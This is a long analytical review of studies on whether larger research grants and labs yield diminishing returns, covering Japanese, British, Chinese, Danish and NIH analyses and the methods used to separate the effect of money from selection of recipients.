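Ohniwa and colleagues examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, using emerging keywords as a measure of new topics. PIs with larger grants generally produced more emerging keywords, so each PI had good reason to ask for more. Output rose in proportion to funding for grants of up to 5 million yen in total (on the order of $50,000) but by less than that above it, so a funder may also have had good reason to refuse larger grants. Highly successful keywords, those that became common within ten years, peaked at grants of 20 to 50 million yen and fell beyond that.

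The study then ranked grant types by their return to the funder. It counted each highly successful keyword as 100 ordinary ones, because roughly one keyword in a hundred is highly successful, and divided the total by the money spent. The five best types all paid less than 5 million yen over three years, and none was reserved for researchers with excellent records.

This ranking is seriously flawed because it credits a grant with everything its PI published in the six years after it began, regardless of who funded the work. A tiny grant to a prolific professor would therefore rank very high even if it contributed nothing to their output. Dividing the increase over the PI's earlier output by the size of the grant would be fairer, and the study has the data to do this. The ranking also ignores papers by co-investigators, who are more common on large grants, as Ohniwa and colleagues acknowledge.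 Both choices favour small grants, so the Japanese result is weaker evidence for them than its huge sample suggests.

In the British study, *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker measured group size by number of people instead of funding. They used replies from 398 of the 2,849 biology PIs they emailed. The average group had 7.3 members, including the PI, and published 22 papers in five years. The number of papers scaled with group size to the power of 0.57. The exponent was almost the same for papers on which the PI was first or last author, the usual positions for a project's leader. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation.

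An exponent of 0.57 looks like a clear case of diminishing returns, but a straight line fits the same data well:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the PI)

As in the earlier example of a PI who writes 2 papers a year alone, the average return falls but the marginal return does not. The line also implies that an extra member adds 19% as many papers as an extra PI, so a funder should pay for larger groups instead of more PIs only if a member costs less than about a fifth as much as a PI. Cook and her co-authors thought so low a cost unlikely in Britain, though they warned that hiring more PIs would probably lower the average quality.

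That threshold depends on who the extra member is. A postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers in five years and a PhD student about 1.5, so a postdoc would be worth hiring if they cost no more than about a third as much as a PI. The 10.1 papers are an estimate for a PI with no group, and some will come from collaborations led by other labs. Because the PIs reported their own group sizes, the results could be biased if small or unproductive groups were less likely to reply.

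### Differences between fields and types of grant

In 2011 China's National Natural Science Foundation raised the average grant in its largest programme from 350,000 to 590,000 yuan. In *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, Duan (2022) examined whether the new grants were the right size, using data on 308 projects in physics, 275 in geography and 156 in management. Duan used data envelopment analysis, which identifies the projects that produced the most output for their money and staff and draws a frontier through them. It then estimates whether making a project on that frontier slightly larger would increase its output more or less than proportionally.

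The most productive combination of funding and staff differed by field. Physics projects averaged 658,000 yuan and seven people but were most productive at about 600,000 yuan and four people. In over half of the physics projects, adding money and staff together was associated with lower output. Geography grants averaged 648,000 yuan, which was about right for producing papers but a little below the 713,000 yuan that was best for producing citations. Management projects needed more people but not more money.

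Duan's results can help a funder adjust grants by about a tenth, but they cannot be used to estimate the effects of doubling them, because the grants in each field were too similar in size. In physics, they ranged only from 450,000 to 760,000 yuan. Duan also left out projects with no recorded output, so the analysis cannot show whether larger grants fail less often.

In *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) studied much larger grants, which the Danish National Research Foundation gives to centres of excellence for about ten years. They found that performance, including citation impact and the share of highly cited articles, rose with grant size. This is stronger evidence in favour of large grants than a rising number of papers would be, since a share does not go up just because a centre publishes more. Over the life of the grant, though,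 performance fell in the largest centres and rose in the smaller half. A centre also differs from a rich lab because, as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, a very large project may involve so many scientists that each has less money.

### Where the results disagree

| Study | Country | Sample | Measure | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortin and Currie | Canada | 374 grant-holders in three disciplines | Papers, citations, best paper, very highly cited papers | Rises, mostly less than proportionally; close to proportional for citations |
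| Mongeon and colleagues | Canada (Quebec) | 12,720 researchers | Papers, average citation score, top-cited papers | Bends at about C$50,000 a year; falls above C$300,000 in natural sciences and engineering |
| Ohniwa and colleagues | Japan | 182,810 grants | Emerging keywords | Proportional up to 5 million yen per grant, then flatter |
| *Research groups* | UK | 398 biology PIs | Papers against group size | Straight line, starting from the PI's own papers |
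| Duan | China | 739 projects in three fields | Papers, citations | Best size differs by field |
| Bloch and colleagues | Denmark | Centres of excellence | Citation impact, share of highly cited articles | Rises with grant size; performance falls over time in the largest centres |

Two reviews of the wider literature seem to contradict each other. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, found 19 studies of grant size and performance. In 17 of them, larger grants had no effect, a negative effect, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some threshold. The other two found positive effects but did not check whether they tapered off. One of the 17 compared South African holders of well-funded research chairs with similar researchers who did not hold one. The chair holders published somewhat more, but each extra paper cost 22 times as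 much.

The count of 17 out of 19 is less decisive than it seems because it groups very different results together. A study in which large grants achieve nothing counts the same as one in which they achieve a good deal, but less per dollar than small grants. The study of Danish centres is among the 17, although the centres' performance rose with grant size.

In contrast, *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a 2017 review, found increasing returns to scale in 15 of the 42 papers it credits with a single overall result, and diminishing returns in only 9. But 9 of the 15 were about whole universities or institutes, which Aagaard and colleagues left out. A university can share an expensive microscope among fifty labs, and its growth doesn't take up any one PI's time. Among the 18 papers about individual PIs or research teams, 5 found diminishing returns,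 4 found increasing returns, 4 found constant returns, 2 found that output per unit of input rose and then fell, and 3 were unclear. The disagreement with Aagaard and colleagues is much smaller at this level, but these papers don't show a consensus for small labs either.

The results for the most successful research are also mixed. Two ordinary NSERC grants produced more very highly cited papers than one double-sized grant, and Japan's largest grants produced fewer highly successful keywords than its medium-sized ones. In Denmark, however, the share of highly cited articles rose with the size of the grant. None of these studies assigned grants at random, so the differences may partly reflect how each funder chose its recipients.

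The studies also differ on where returns begin to fall. In Quebec, returns first decline at about C$50,000 a year, and in Japan at 5 million yen for a whole grant. In the NIH studies that Aagaard and colleagues cite, the decline begins at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Part of the gap arises because American grants often pay some of the PI's salary, while Japanese grants pay none of it. A funder who copied a threshold from another country could easily set it several times too high or too low.

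## Measuring returns to grant size at the NIH

The NIH gives larger grants than the Canadian and Japanese agencies, and since 2010 its staff have published three analyses of how an investigator's output varies with funding. This work produced three figures, $700,000, $300,000 and $400,000 a year. They do not all mark the same point on the returns curve, so they should not be read as competing estimates of the right size for a lab. The first two also cover only direct costs, while the third includes overheads.

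### The NIGMS analyses of 2010 and 2016

Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, published the first analysis on the institute's blog (NIGMS, 2010). For each of the 2,938 investigators who held at least one NIGMS R01 or P01 in fiscal year 2006, he added up the direct costs of all their NIH R01s and P01s. He counted the papers from 2007 to mid-2010 that he could link to those grants, and averaged the impact factors of the journals that published them. The median investigator had $220,000 a year, six papers and an average impact factor of 5.5.

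Berg grouped the investigators by funding and plotted each group's median number of papers and median impact factor. Both rose with funding and peaked at about $700,000 a year. He called the analysis preliminary and warned that it left out money from outside the NIH. Two months later, in a follow-up now archived in NIGMS's *Scientific Productivity*, he plotted each investigator separately. The correlation between funding and number of papers was only 0.14, so a linear fit would explain about 2% of the variation in papers among investigators.

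In the follow-up, Berg described a plateau rather than a peak. A peak would mean that the richest labs would publish more if the NIH gave them less, while a plateau means only that their last dollars produced no extra papers. *Research groups*, the British study, reports that Berg found a decline above about $750,000, but his two posts don't settle whether there was one. The $750,000 figure may instead come from NIGMS policy, which has long required special approval from the institute's advisory council above that level of direct costs, according to NIGMS's *Biomedical Research Enterprise*.

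Berg's use of a single year's funding probably exaggerates how sharply returns diminish. Some investigators with $700,000 in 2006 had unusually high funding that year and would lose a grant before 2010. Some with $100,000 were between grants. Both groups' papers reflect several years of more typical funding, so labs with high funding in 2006 look less productive per dollar than they were, and labs with low funding look more productive.

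In 2016 Basson, Lorsch and Dorsey repeated the analysis for investigators who held an NIGMS grant in 2010. They used each investigator's average NIH funding from 2009 to 2011, which reduces this problem. Wahls reports that they found papers and citations tapered off above $300,000 a year in direct costs and then diminished further, apart from a small jump above $500,000.

The top of their curve is hard to interpret because they included centre grants, which can support many labs, and attributed each centre's entire budget and all its papers to one investigator. A centre made up of five ordinary labs has about five times the funding and five times the papers of one lab, so it appears on the graph as a single large lab with no diminishing returns. That might account for part of the jump above $500,000. It also means the curve for single labs may bend more sharply than the published one.

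### Five papers from the first R01, one from the third

Wahls reports an estimate that a first R01, at $200,000 a year in direct costs, produces about five papers over the life of the grant, while a third R01 adds only about one. He gives this estimate straight after the 2016 results, but he cites Lorsch's 2015 article for it. The estimate probably goes back to Berg's data on 2006 grants, since Lorsch relied on Berg's analysis in a January 2015 blog post.

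In the post *A Shared Responsibility*, Lorsch favored smaller labs partly because, as Alberts had pointed out, a PI has limited time. He also argued that a funder should support a wide range of research because nobody can know in advance where the next breakthrough will come from. He made an exception for applied projects such as clinical trials, which can require large teams. With a fixed budget, he wrote, a third R01 for one investigator means that another productive scientist loses their only grant, or that a promising newcomer can't get started.

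If the estimate is right, a PI's third R01 produces far fewer papers than another PI's first. A power law that gives five papers for the first R01 and one more for the third has an exponent of about 0.36, slightly below the lowest exponent for papers in Fortin and Currie's Canadian data. The second R01 would then add about 1.4 papers, so one PI with three grants would publish 7.4 papers, compared with 15 from three equally good PIs with one grant each. Giving the third grant to a newcomer instead would yield more papers if the newcomer were more than a fifth as productive as the established PI was on a first grant.

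Wahls goes further and concludes that about 80% of the money spent on third grants is unproductive compared with what an unfunded investigator would do with it. That assumes the unfunded investigator would also publish five papers. An analysis that Berg posted in 2011 provides some support for this assumption. It covered 789 R01s from 2006, of which 357 were new grants and 432 were renewals. Grants that peer reviewers scored better led to more papers and citations, but the relationship was loose, and highly cited papers came from grants across the whole range of scores. Except at the very best scores, new grants led to about as many highly cited papers as renewals did.

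An applicant who just misses the cut-off may therefore do nearly as well as one who just makes it. But 93% of these grants had scores in the top 20%, so they provide little evidence about applicants far below the cut-off. A funder who moved enough money to support thousands of new investigators would have to fund applicants that far down.

The median R01 in the same data had seven linked papers in about four years, and the mean was about eight. Both are higher than Lorsch's five, possibly because a paper that acknowledges several grants counts towards each of them.

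### Counting grants in points

In 2017 Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues extended the work from NIGMS to the whole NIH in *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*. They studied 71,936 investigators who had NIH grants between 1996 and 2014.

In a January talk, *Next Generation Investigators NAS Initiative*, Lauer (2017) called dollars, effort and the number of grants all problematic as measures of an investigator's support. Counting grants, for example, treats an R01 as equal to a small R21 or a large P01. The alternative was a point score, later known as the Grant Support Index (GSI). A PI gets 7 points for running an R01 alone and 6 for sharing one. The corresponding scores are 5 and 4 for an R21, 4 and 3 for an R03, and 11 and 10 for a large centre grant. Someone with an R01, an R21 and a share in a second R01 has 18 points, equivalent to about 2.6 R01s.

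Lauer and colleagues set the points without knowing the outcomes, so they couldn't choose, even unconsciously, weights that would produce the curve they expected. The weights could still be wrong. Lauer described the index as a measure of a PI's "committed bandwidth", and it tracks money poorly. A P01 is worth the same 7 points as an R01, whatever it costs. Two PIs who share an R01 have 12 points between them, although the NIH pays for the grant only once. A curve of output against points is a reasonable test of Alberts's theory that a PI's attention runs out, but a funder dividing a budget needs curves in dollars, which Lauer and colleagues also drew.

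Their analysis went roughly as follows:

1. Add up each investigator's support per year, in points or dollars.
2. Find the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) of the investigator's NIH-funded papers.
3. Summarise the scores in three ways: the highest RCR, the median RCR, and the annual weighted RCR, which is the sum of the scores per year.
4. Fit a Cobb-Douglas production function, an economist's formula for how output depends on inputs. With funding as the only input, it is the power law Y = aF^b.
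5. Take the first derivative of the fitted function and plot it against funding as the marginal return.

Marginal returns declined on all three measures. The annual weighted RCR is the most useful to a funder because it is the only total. The median RCR describes a lab's typical paper, and the highest RCR describes its best paper.

One possible explanation for the decline is that large grants tend to pay for expensive kinds of research. A study of patients may cost more per paper than a study of yeast. Lauer and colleagues therefore drew separate curves for each NIH institute and for human and non-human research. They drew another for "elite" investigators, in case the best scientists could make full use of more money. According to Wahls, diminishing returns appeared in all of these groups.

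Differences in cost between broad fields are therefore unlikely to explain all of the diminishing returns. Cost differences could still explain part of them, since the non-human category includes work on both monkeys and yeast, which differ in cost. The result for elite investigators undermines the idea that the best labs can grow without limit, though they may still merit larger grants than other labs.

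Lauer's talk also included a measure of training, which citation counts miss. NIH staff treated a PI as the mentor of a new investigator if the two had written at least two papers together with the PI as last author. They found no relationship between a mentor's funding in 2016 and the number of new grant winners the mentor had trained. If large labs train no more future PIs than small ones, returns in training diminish even faster than returns in papers. But the comparison excludes PIs who trained no new investigators, so it can't show whether larger labs are more likely to train at least one. The mentor's funding in 2016 may also differ a lot from what it was when the trainee was in the lab.

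### What the $400,000 peak means

Wahls took his "sweet spot" of $400,000 in total costs from the dollar plots of Lauer and colleagues, in which the marginal return peaks at about that level. A peak in marginal return is not a peak in average return, as the earlier example of start-up costs showed. But there is also some doubt about what the plots measure. Wahls's caption describes the vertical axis as the first derivative of the Cobb-Douglas function, and that could mean either of two things:

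- the slope in dollars, dY/dF, which is the extra output from one more dollar;
- the slope in logarithms, d(ln Y)/d(ln F), which is the elasticity.

The second reading is possible because economists usually fit this function in logarithms, as ln Y = ln a + b ln F, where the slope is b. A pure power law with b below 1 wouldn't peak at $400,000 on either reading, because its slope in dollars falls from the first dollar and its slope in logarithms is constant. The fitted curve must therefore have had an elasticity that changes as funding rises.

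The average return rises with funding as long as the elasticity is above 1, and falls when it is below 1. The level at which the elasticity peaks is irrelevant. That gives three possibilities:

| What the plot shows | Grant size with the highest average return |
|---|---|
| Extra output per dollar | Above $400,000, if a lab with no grant produces nothing |
| Elasticity, with a peak above 1 | Above $400,000, where the elasticity falls back to 1, unless very small grants do better still |
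| Elasticity, with a peak below 1 | The smallest grant in the data |

The most efficient grant is either larger or smaller than Wahls's $400,000, depending on which of the three cases applies.

Wahls interprets the plot as showing extra output per extra dollar. His estimate that the marginal return at $200,000 and $800,000 is 25% to 40% of the peak allows a rough test of this interpretation. An R01 costs about $300,000 in total, so a third R01 takes a PI from $600,000 to $900,000. If the plot shows extra output per extra dollar, and straight lines join the points, a third R01 adds about one and a half times as much output as a first. That contradicts the same article's estimate that the first yields five papers and the third yields one. If the plot shows the elasticity instead, the two estimates are consistent as long as the elasticity peaks between 0.65 and 0.85.

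This test is far from conclusive, because the five-to-one estimate is about papers and the plot is about citations. But it suggests that the plot shows an elasticity that never reaches 1. If so, output comes closest to growing in proportion to funding at $400,000, but output per NIH dollar is highest for the smallest grants.

Diminishing returns don't imply that the NIH should give everyone a tiny grant. PIs with very little NIH money may have other funders, and would have published something without it. Some small awards are also not separate grants. A reviewer of Wahls's article found that 1,154 of the 2,019 R01 awards below $200,000 in 2015 were administrative supplements, which help existing projects meet higher costs.

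A fairer calculation would count only the output that NIH money added. Suppose the elasticity peaks at 0.75 and declines steadily on either side, reaching zero at about $140,000, and that PIs below that level would have published as much without an NIH grant. A grant of about $600,000 then adds the most output per dollar. This is close to the earlier guess of $650,000 to $675,000, which assumed the plot showed output per dollar. Both figures depend on curves drawn through three points, so they are better evidence that $400,000 is too low than that $600,000 is right.

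### Putting the thresholds on one scale

The rule that total costs are about one and a half times direct costs closely matches data from the National Institute of Mental Health. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (Perlis, 2025) reports an average overhead rate of 47.9% across 5,143 projects. The last column of the table divides direct costs by $210,000, the median for an NIGMS R01 in 2015 according to NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes*.

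| Source | What happens at the threshold | Direct costs | Total costs | Number of R01s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGMS, 2010 | Papers stop rising | $700,000 | $1,050,000 | 3.3 |
| NIGMS, 2016 | Papers and citations begin to taper off | $300,000 | $450,000 | 1.4 |
| Wahls, 2018 | Plotted marginal return peaks | $270,000 | $400,000 | 1.3 |

The thresholds from 2016 and 2018 are close, because overhead rates vary so much between institutions (the standard deviation in Perlis's data is 16 percentage points) that $300,000 in direct costs can easily correspond to a total of $395,000 to $490,000. Both thresholds mark roughly where the marginal return starts to fall, and Berg's $700,000 marks where it reaches zero. If a lab produces nothing without a grant, its average return must peak between those two points, where it equals the marginal return. The most efficient grant for a typical NIH lab would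 therefore be between about $400,000 and $1 million in total costs.

The upper limit is the weaker of the two. Most of Berg's investigators had far less than $700,000, and his funding figures are in 2006 dollars, which bought more research than the same sum does now. His plateau also conflicts with the plots that Wahls reproduces. Their vertical axes are logarithmic and so can't show zero or negative values, which means that output was still rising with funding wherever the curves appear. The plots mark funding levels as high as $2 million.

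The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, a newer NIGMS award that replaces an investigator's separate NIGMS grants with a single one, falls inside this range. According to NIGMS, the first 123 awards had median direct costs of $399,842 a year, or about $600,000 in total costs. The institute based those amounts on the investigators' previous budgets, which it cut by an average of 12%, not on a calculation of the most efficient size. It announced the awards in April 2016, three months before its staff published their finding that returns taper off above $300,000, so the amounts don't show how it responded to that finding.

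### Whole institutions and the NIH's own laboratories

Wahls also looked for diminishing returns at the level of universities and research institutes in *High cost of bias* (2018), which used data from 2006 to 2015 on a cross-section of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018), productivity in both papers and citations was lower where funding per institution, per award or per investigator was higher.

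Productivity here seems to mean output per dollar, so the average return falls with funding, though large institutions could still publish far more in total. The method can also find a falling average where none exists, because it compares output per dollar with dollars. If two institutions each spend $100 million and publish 1,000 papers, but $90 million is recorded for one in the study period and $110 million for the other, the first will appear to publish 11.1 papers per million dollars and the second 9.1. Errors like this are probably small compared with the funding range of $3 million to $440 million. Money from other sources is a more serious problem, since a university that gets little from the NIH may pay for more of its research in other ways.

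Wahls's correlation with funding per investigator is more relevant to a funder than his correlation with funding per institution, because a university, unlike a lab, can grow without taking up more of any one PI's time. The same problems affect both correlations.

The NIH also runs its own laboratories, whose senior scientists don't have to apply for grants. Outside reviewers usually assess their work every four years. Zheng and colleagues compared 1,594 "intramural" grants to these labs with 97,054 "extramural" grants to universities and other outside institutions, using 621,138 papers from projects that began between 2009 and 2019. They found that which kind of lab ranks higher depends on how output is measured. The comparison doesn't directly test whether large labs are less efficient than small ones, because although intramural grants are larger on average, one can pay for an entire lab,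 whereas outside scientists often have to combine several grants.

In the raw figures, extramural grants produced more papers and higher RCRs per dollar than intramural projects. They also did better on a computer model's predictions of which papers clinical articles would later cite. The gap in actual clinical citations was smaller, and there was none for projects of some lengths. Zheng and colleagues then controlled for the project's topic and for the PI's publications, earlier projects and collaborators. With these controls, extramural grants still led in papers and RCR but fell behind on clinical citations. The pattern was the same when the researchers matched each intramural project with its closest extramural counterpart or its closest four.

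Universities subsidise research because overhead payments don't cover all of their costs, and this could make extramural grants look cheaper than they are. When Zheng and colleagues raised extramural overheads by 30% to allow for the subsidy, the extramural lead in papers and RCR shrank but did not disappear, and the intramural lead in clinical citations grew. That intramural lead doesn't seem to come from doing more research on people, because the longer projects in the NIH's own labs were less focused on human subjects than the longer projects outside.

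The sample limits what a funder can infer about established labs. Zheng and colleagues dropped 70,297 projects with renewals because a project's subject may drift over time, so the comparison leaves out many long-running grants. They also excluded papers with both intramural and extramural funding. Their data end in 2020, and clinical citations take about seven years to build up, so the intramural advantage on that measure comes mostly from projects in the first few years of the sample.

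## Separating the effect of money from the choice of recipients

The curves so far compare labs funded at different levels. Labs that receive $800,000 a year differ from labs that receive $400,000 in more than money, so a plot of output against funding mixes the effect of the extra $400,000 with the effects of those other differences. Economists call the general problem endogeneity. Its main cause here is selection, because funders choose which labs get more money.

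Selection can bias the curve in either direction. Better scientists win more grants, so some of the apparent return to money is a return to talent. Differences in research costs can instead make the return look too small. If a paper costs $50,000 in one field and $150,000 in another, labs with $200,000 in the first field and labs with $600,000 in the second all publish four papers. Funding then appears to have no effect, even if output is exactly proportional to funding within each field. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants also understates the effect of funding if the rejected applicants find money elsewhere.

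### How selection alone can bend a curve

Imagine 250 PIs, of whom 125 are strong and 125 are weak. A strong PI publishes 8 papers and a weak one publishes 2, and money makes no difference to either. Each PI applies for three grants. A strong PI has a 60% chance of winning each one, and a weak PI has a 20% chance. The expected results are:

| Grants held | Strong PIs | Weak PIs | Average papers per PI |
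|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 36 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 54 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 7.8 |

A funder who plots papers against grants for the grant-holders will see apparent diminishing returns. The second grant seems to add 2.3 papers and the third only 0.9. A power law through the first and last of these points has an exponent of about 0.48, although the true exponent is zero. The curve rises because PIs with two grants are more likely to be strong than PIs with one. It then flattens because most PIs with two grants are already strong, so the share of strong PIs can't be much higher among those with three. A funder who moved third grants to newcomers because of this curve would gain nothing.

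According to Mairesse and colleagues, a later analysis by Berg found that researchers with one NIH grant had a median of 11.5 papers and those with two had 23.5, but that each further grant was associated with a much smaller increase. Either the selection of recipients or the limits of a PI's attention could produce this pattern. Mairesse and colleagues also criticize the NIH-wide analysis by Lauer's team for not controlling for the possibility that investigators with more grants were already more productive. The separate curve for elite investigators reduces this problem a little, but even elite investigators differ in ability.

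### Two questions about a grant

People often confuse the question of whether winning a grant affects a scientist's output with the question of whether the next dollar adds less to the output of a lab that already has several grants than to that of a lab with one or none. A funder considering a cap needs the answer to the second question.

Most of the careful studies measure the effect of winning a grant, since funding agencies keep records of who won and who lost. An average increase in output of only a few per cent wouldn't be evidence of diminishing returns, because the effect might be equally small for a scientist with no other grant.

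### Applicants on either side of the cut-off

The NIH funds applications mostly in order of their reviewers' scores until the money runs out. An applicant who just makes the cut-off should be very similar to one who just misses it, except that one of them gets a grant. A regression discontinuity design compares the two. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) applied this design to 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 researchers between 1980 and 2000. The cut-off depended on each institute's budget and on the competition that year, so applicants could not aim for it.

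The cut-off did not fully determine who got funding, because institute directors sometimes funded applications out of order and unsuccessful applicants could revise and resubmit. Eventually 96% of the applications on the winning side got funding, as did 24% on the losing side. Jacob and Lefgren therefore treated the cut-off as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects output only by changing the chance of funding. In its simplest form, the method divides the jump in output at the cut-off by the jump in the share of applicants with funding. For instance, if output rose by half a paper and the share by 50 percentage points, each grant would account for one extra paper.

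"The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity" (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) estimates that an R01, worth $1.7 million on average, led to 0.85 extra papers over the next five years, compared with a mean of 14.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.07 to 2.77. An ordinary regression that controlled for the review score and the applicant's record gave an estimate of 1.18 extra papers, or about 7% more than unsuccessful applicants published. The estimated gain in citations was 8% and not statistically significant.

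Jacob and Lefgren checked their method by applying it to papers published before the application, where it should have found no difference because the grant can't have affected them. But researchers who won because they just made the cut-off had published 5.5 fewer papers in the previous ten years than comparable losers. That suggests the estimate of 0.85 is too low, and since the ordinary regression's estimate is probably too high, they treat the two figures as likely bounds. However, a gap of 5.5 papers is several times the effect they were trying to measure, so the true figure could be further from one paper than these bounds imply.

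Even so, the top of the confidence interval is well below the five papers that Wahls attributes to a first R01. Wahls's figure counts papers that name the grant, while the regression discontinuity estimates how many papers would not have existed without it.

The effect may be so small because extra money does little for these researchers, or because the losers replaced most of the money they didn't get. Jacob and Lefgren found that winning an R01 reduced a researcher's funding from the National Science Foundation by about $22,000 over five years, which is tiny next to $1.7 million. They also read the acknowledgements in two papers by each of about 500 randomly chosen researchers. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding, and the losers' papers were as likely as the winners' to list at least one. Co-authors' grants may therefore have kept some of the losers' projects going. However,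 projects that ended for lack of money produced no papers to sample, which weakens this evidence.

The same researchers also studied the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, which pay for up to three years of a young scientist's training. A fellowship led to 0.86 extra papers in five years, or about 20% more, for far less money than an R01. It is often the only funding a postdoc has. The contrast with R01s could arise because established scientists can replace a lost grant and postdocs can't, or because money does more for people who have little of it, and these results don't settle which explanation is right.

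Replacement funding affects what a funder can conclude from the estimate, which measures the effect of winning an R01 instead of the next best option. It would be close to zero if the next best option were nearly as good. It is a poor guide to the effect of an overall cut to the NIH's budget, because co-authors would then lose their grants too. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by comparing whole research areas. They estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding in an area led to a net 2.3 more patents by private firms. That is useful for setting the NIH's budget, but it doesn't show how to divide the money among labs.

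In principle, the cut-off could answer the second question if one measured the jump separately for applicants with no other grant and for applicants with two, but the estimates would probably be too imprecise. If the sample split evenly between the two groups, the confidence interval for the difference between their jumps would extend almost four papers either way. That is just precise enough to detect the difference between a first grant that adds five papers and a third that adds one. A smaller gap seems more likely given that the average effect is about one paper, and the comparison could not distinguish a first grant that adds 1.5 papers from a third that adds 0.5.

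### Other comparisons of winners and losers

Results from New Zealand are similar. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) studied the teams behind 1,263 proposals to the country's Marsden Fund, using the reviewers' evaluations to control for selection. Mairesse and colleagues report that, in this study, winning a grant was associated with 3% to 5% more papers a year, or 5% to 8% more when papers are weighted by citations.

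Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery among shortlisted applicants, so chance alone decides who wins. In a follow-up of 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years, the winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers, but the plausible range ran from 33% fewer to 39% more. A sample of 88 is far too small to detect an effect as small as the 7% that Jacob and Lefgren found.

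One study suggests that grants may increase the number of papers more than their quality. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) estimates how education researchers' output changed after they won grants from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers published more in all four divisions the study covers, but citations per paper fell, clearly in three divisions and less clearly in the fourth. Their papers also did not appear in more highly cited journals than before.

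### Near misses early in a career

Being turned down for a grant may hurt a young scientist more. The twofold gap in later funding between narrow winners and narrow losers, mentioned earlier, reflects applicants' behavior as well as funders' decisions. *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, Williams's news article in The Scientist, describes research on an early-career award in which such a gap built up over eight years, partly because the losers were less likely to apply for other grants.

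Other evidence points to larger effects on younger researchers. In ordinary regressions, Jacob and Lefgren found that an R01 raised output more for researchers under 45 than for older ones. Mairesse and colleagues cite an earlier study of National Science Foundation grants by Arora and Gambardella, which found modest gains except among young scientists. But early success doesn't always lead to more money. Jacob and Lefgren found no sign that postdoctoral fellows received more NIH funding six to ten years later.

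Near-miss studies also matter for reading a returns curve, because the more luck explains the difference between rich and poor labs, the less selection on talent distorts the curve. But an early winner, even a lucky one, has had years to train staff and collect equipment, so this year's papers result partly from money received long before this year's grant.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

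Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, which let the agency fund more scientists and give each of them more money. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, compared scientists who won their first R01 before the doubling with scientists who won theirs towards the end of it. He matched each group to scientists with similar records who had not yet won an R01, for a total of 14,547 people. This let him compare the effect of a first R01 when money was scarce and when it was plentiful.

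Funding had a worse effect when money was plentiful. Compared with the earlier period, winners published 14% fewer papers over five years, those papers drew 16% fewer citations, and their content was 9% less novel. The drop was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest. Lerchenmueller concludes that easier money led the best scientists to choose safer projects.

The fall in papers was probably caused by other changes that came along with bigger grants, not by the extra money. The average R01 grew by about $40,000 a year, or 16%. If that growth caused the 14% fall in papers, the elasticity would be about −1, so a lab would lose output in proportion to its increase in funding. No other evidence on grant size shows an effect close to that. The NIH budget stopped growing in 2003, after the boom had drawn more people into biomedical research, so the later winners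 faced tougher competition for money during much of their first five years.

Matching also has the general weakness that it removes only differences the researcher can observe. *Project Selection in NIH* offers some reassurance. It treats the extra money the NIH received from the American stimulus package as a natural experiment, and compares the projects that money funded with regular ones. Observable features of the projects and their teams largely explained the differences in quality. If the NIH selects mainly on features that appear in its records, careful matching can remove much of the selection bias.

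### What the next dollar does

Testing whether an extra dollar matters less to a rich lab requires changes in the funding of labs that already have some. Swings in the budgets of individual NIH institutes are one source of such changes. In *Public Research Funding and Scientific Productivity* (2018), Sattari and Weinberg studied 137,499 PIs over 31 years. They assigned each PI to the institutes that funded the PI's first year, then used later changes in those institutes' budgets to predict changes in the PI's funding. A scientist who started out with cancer funding gets more money when Congress favours cancer research, even if the scientist's work hasn't improved.

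Sattari and Weinberg report that increases in funding raised productivity. They allowed for a curved relationship, but their conference abstract gives no figure for the effect or for how quickly it declines. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because the outside variation comes from 27 institutes and centres over 31 years, or at most 837 separate budgets, many of which rose and fell together. Congress may also give more to a field because its science is going well, so the budget may not be entirely independent of the output.

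Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payroll records from 72 university campuses to see whom each grant supported. They counted every biomedical paper by anyone on a lab's payroll, even if it did not mention the grant. The average lab had about $362,000 a year, and when it received another $100,000, it spent three-quarters of the direct costs on staff.

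They compared each lab with itself over time by using fixed effects, which remove every difference between labs that stays constant. They also checked whether papers rose before the money arrived as well as after. Without fixed effects, a lab's papers were strongly related to its later funding but only weakly to its past funding. Next year's grant can't have produced this year's papers, so the strong link reflects which labs were chosen for funding. With fixed effects, the link to later funding was weak, and each extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, over half of them in the third year.

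At that rate, $1.7 million would produce about 14 papers, compared with the one that Jacob and Lefgren found. Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Jacob and Lefgren counted only papers by the applicant, and the applicants they studied who were turned down could find other funding. Most of the papers in the payroll study came from staff and trainees working without the PI, sometimes after they had left the lab. When Sattari and colleagues counted only papers that acknowledged the grant, the effect fell to 0.12 papers per $100,000, or about two papers for $1.7 million, and somewhat more after allowing for inflation. They also warn that their main estimate could be too high, because the NIH may spot labs that are about to become more productive.

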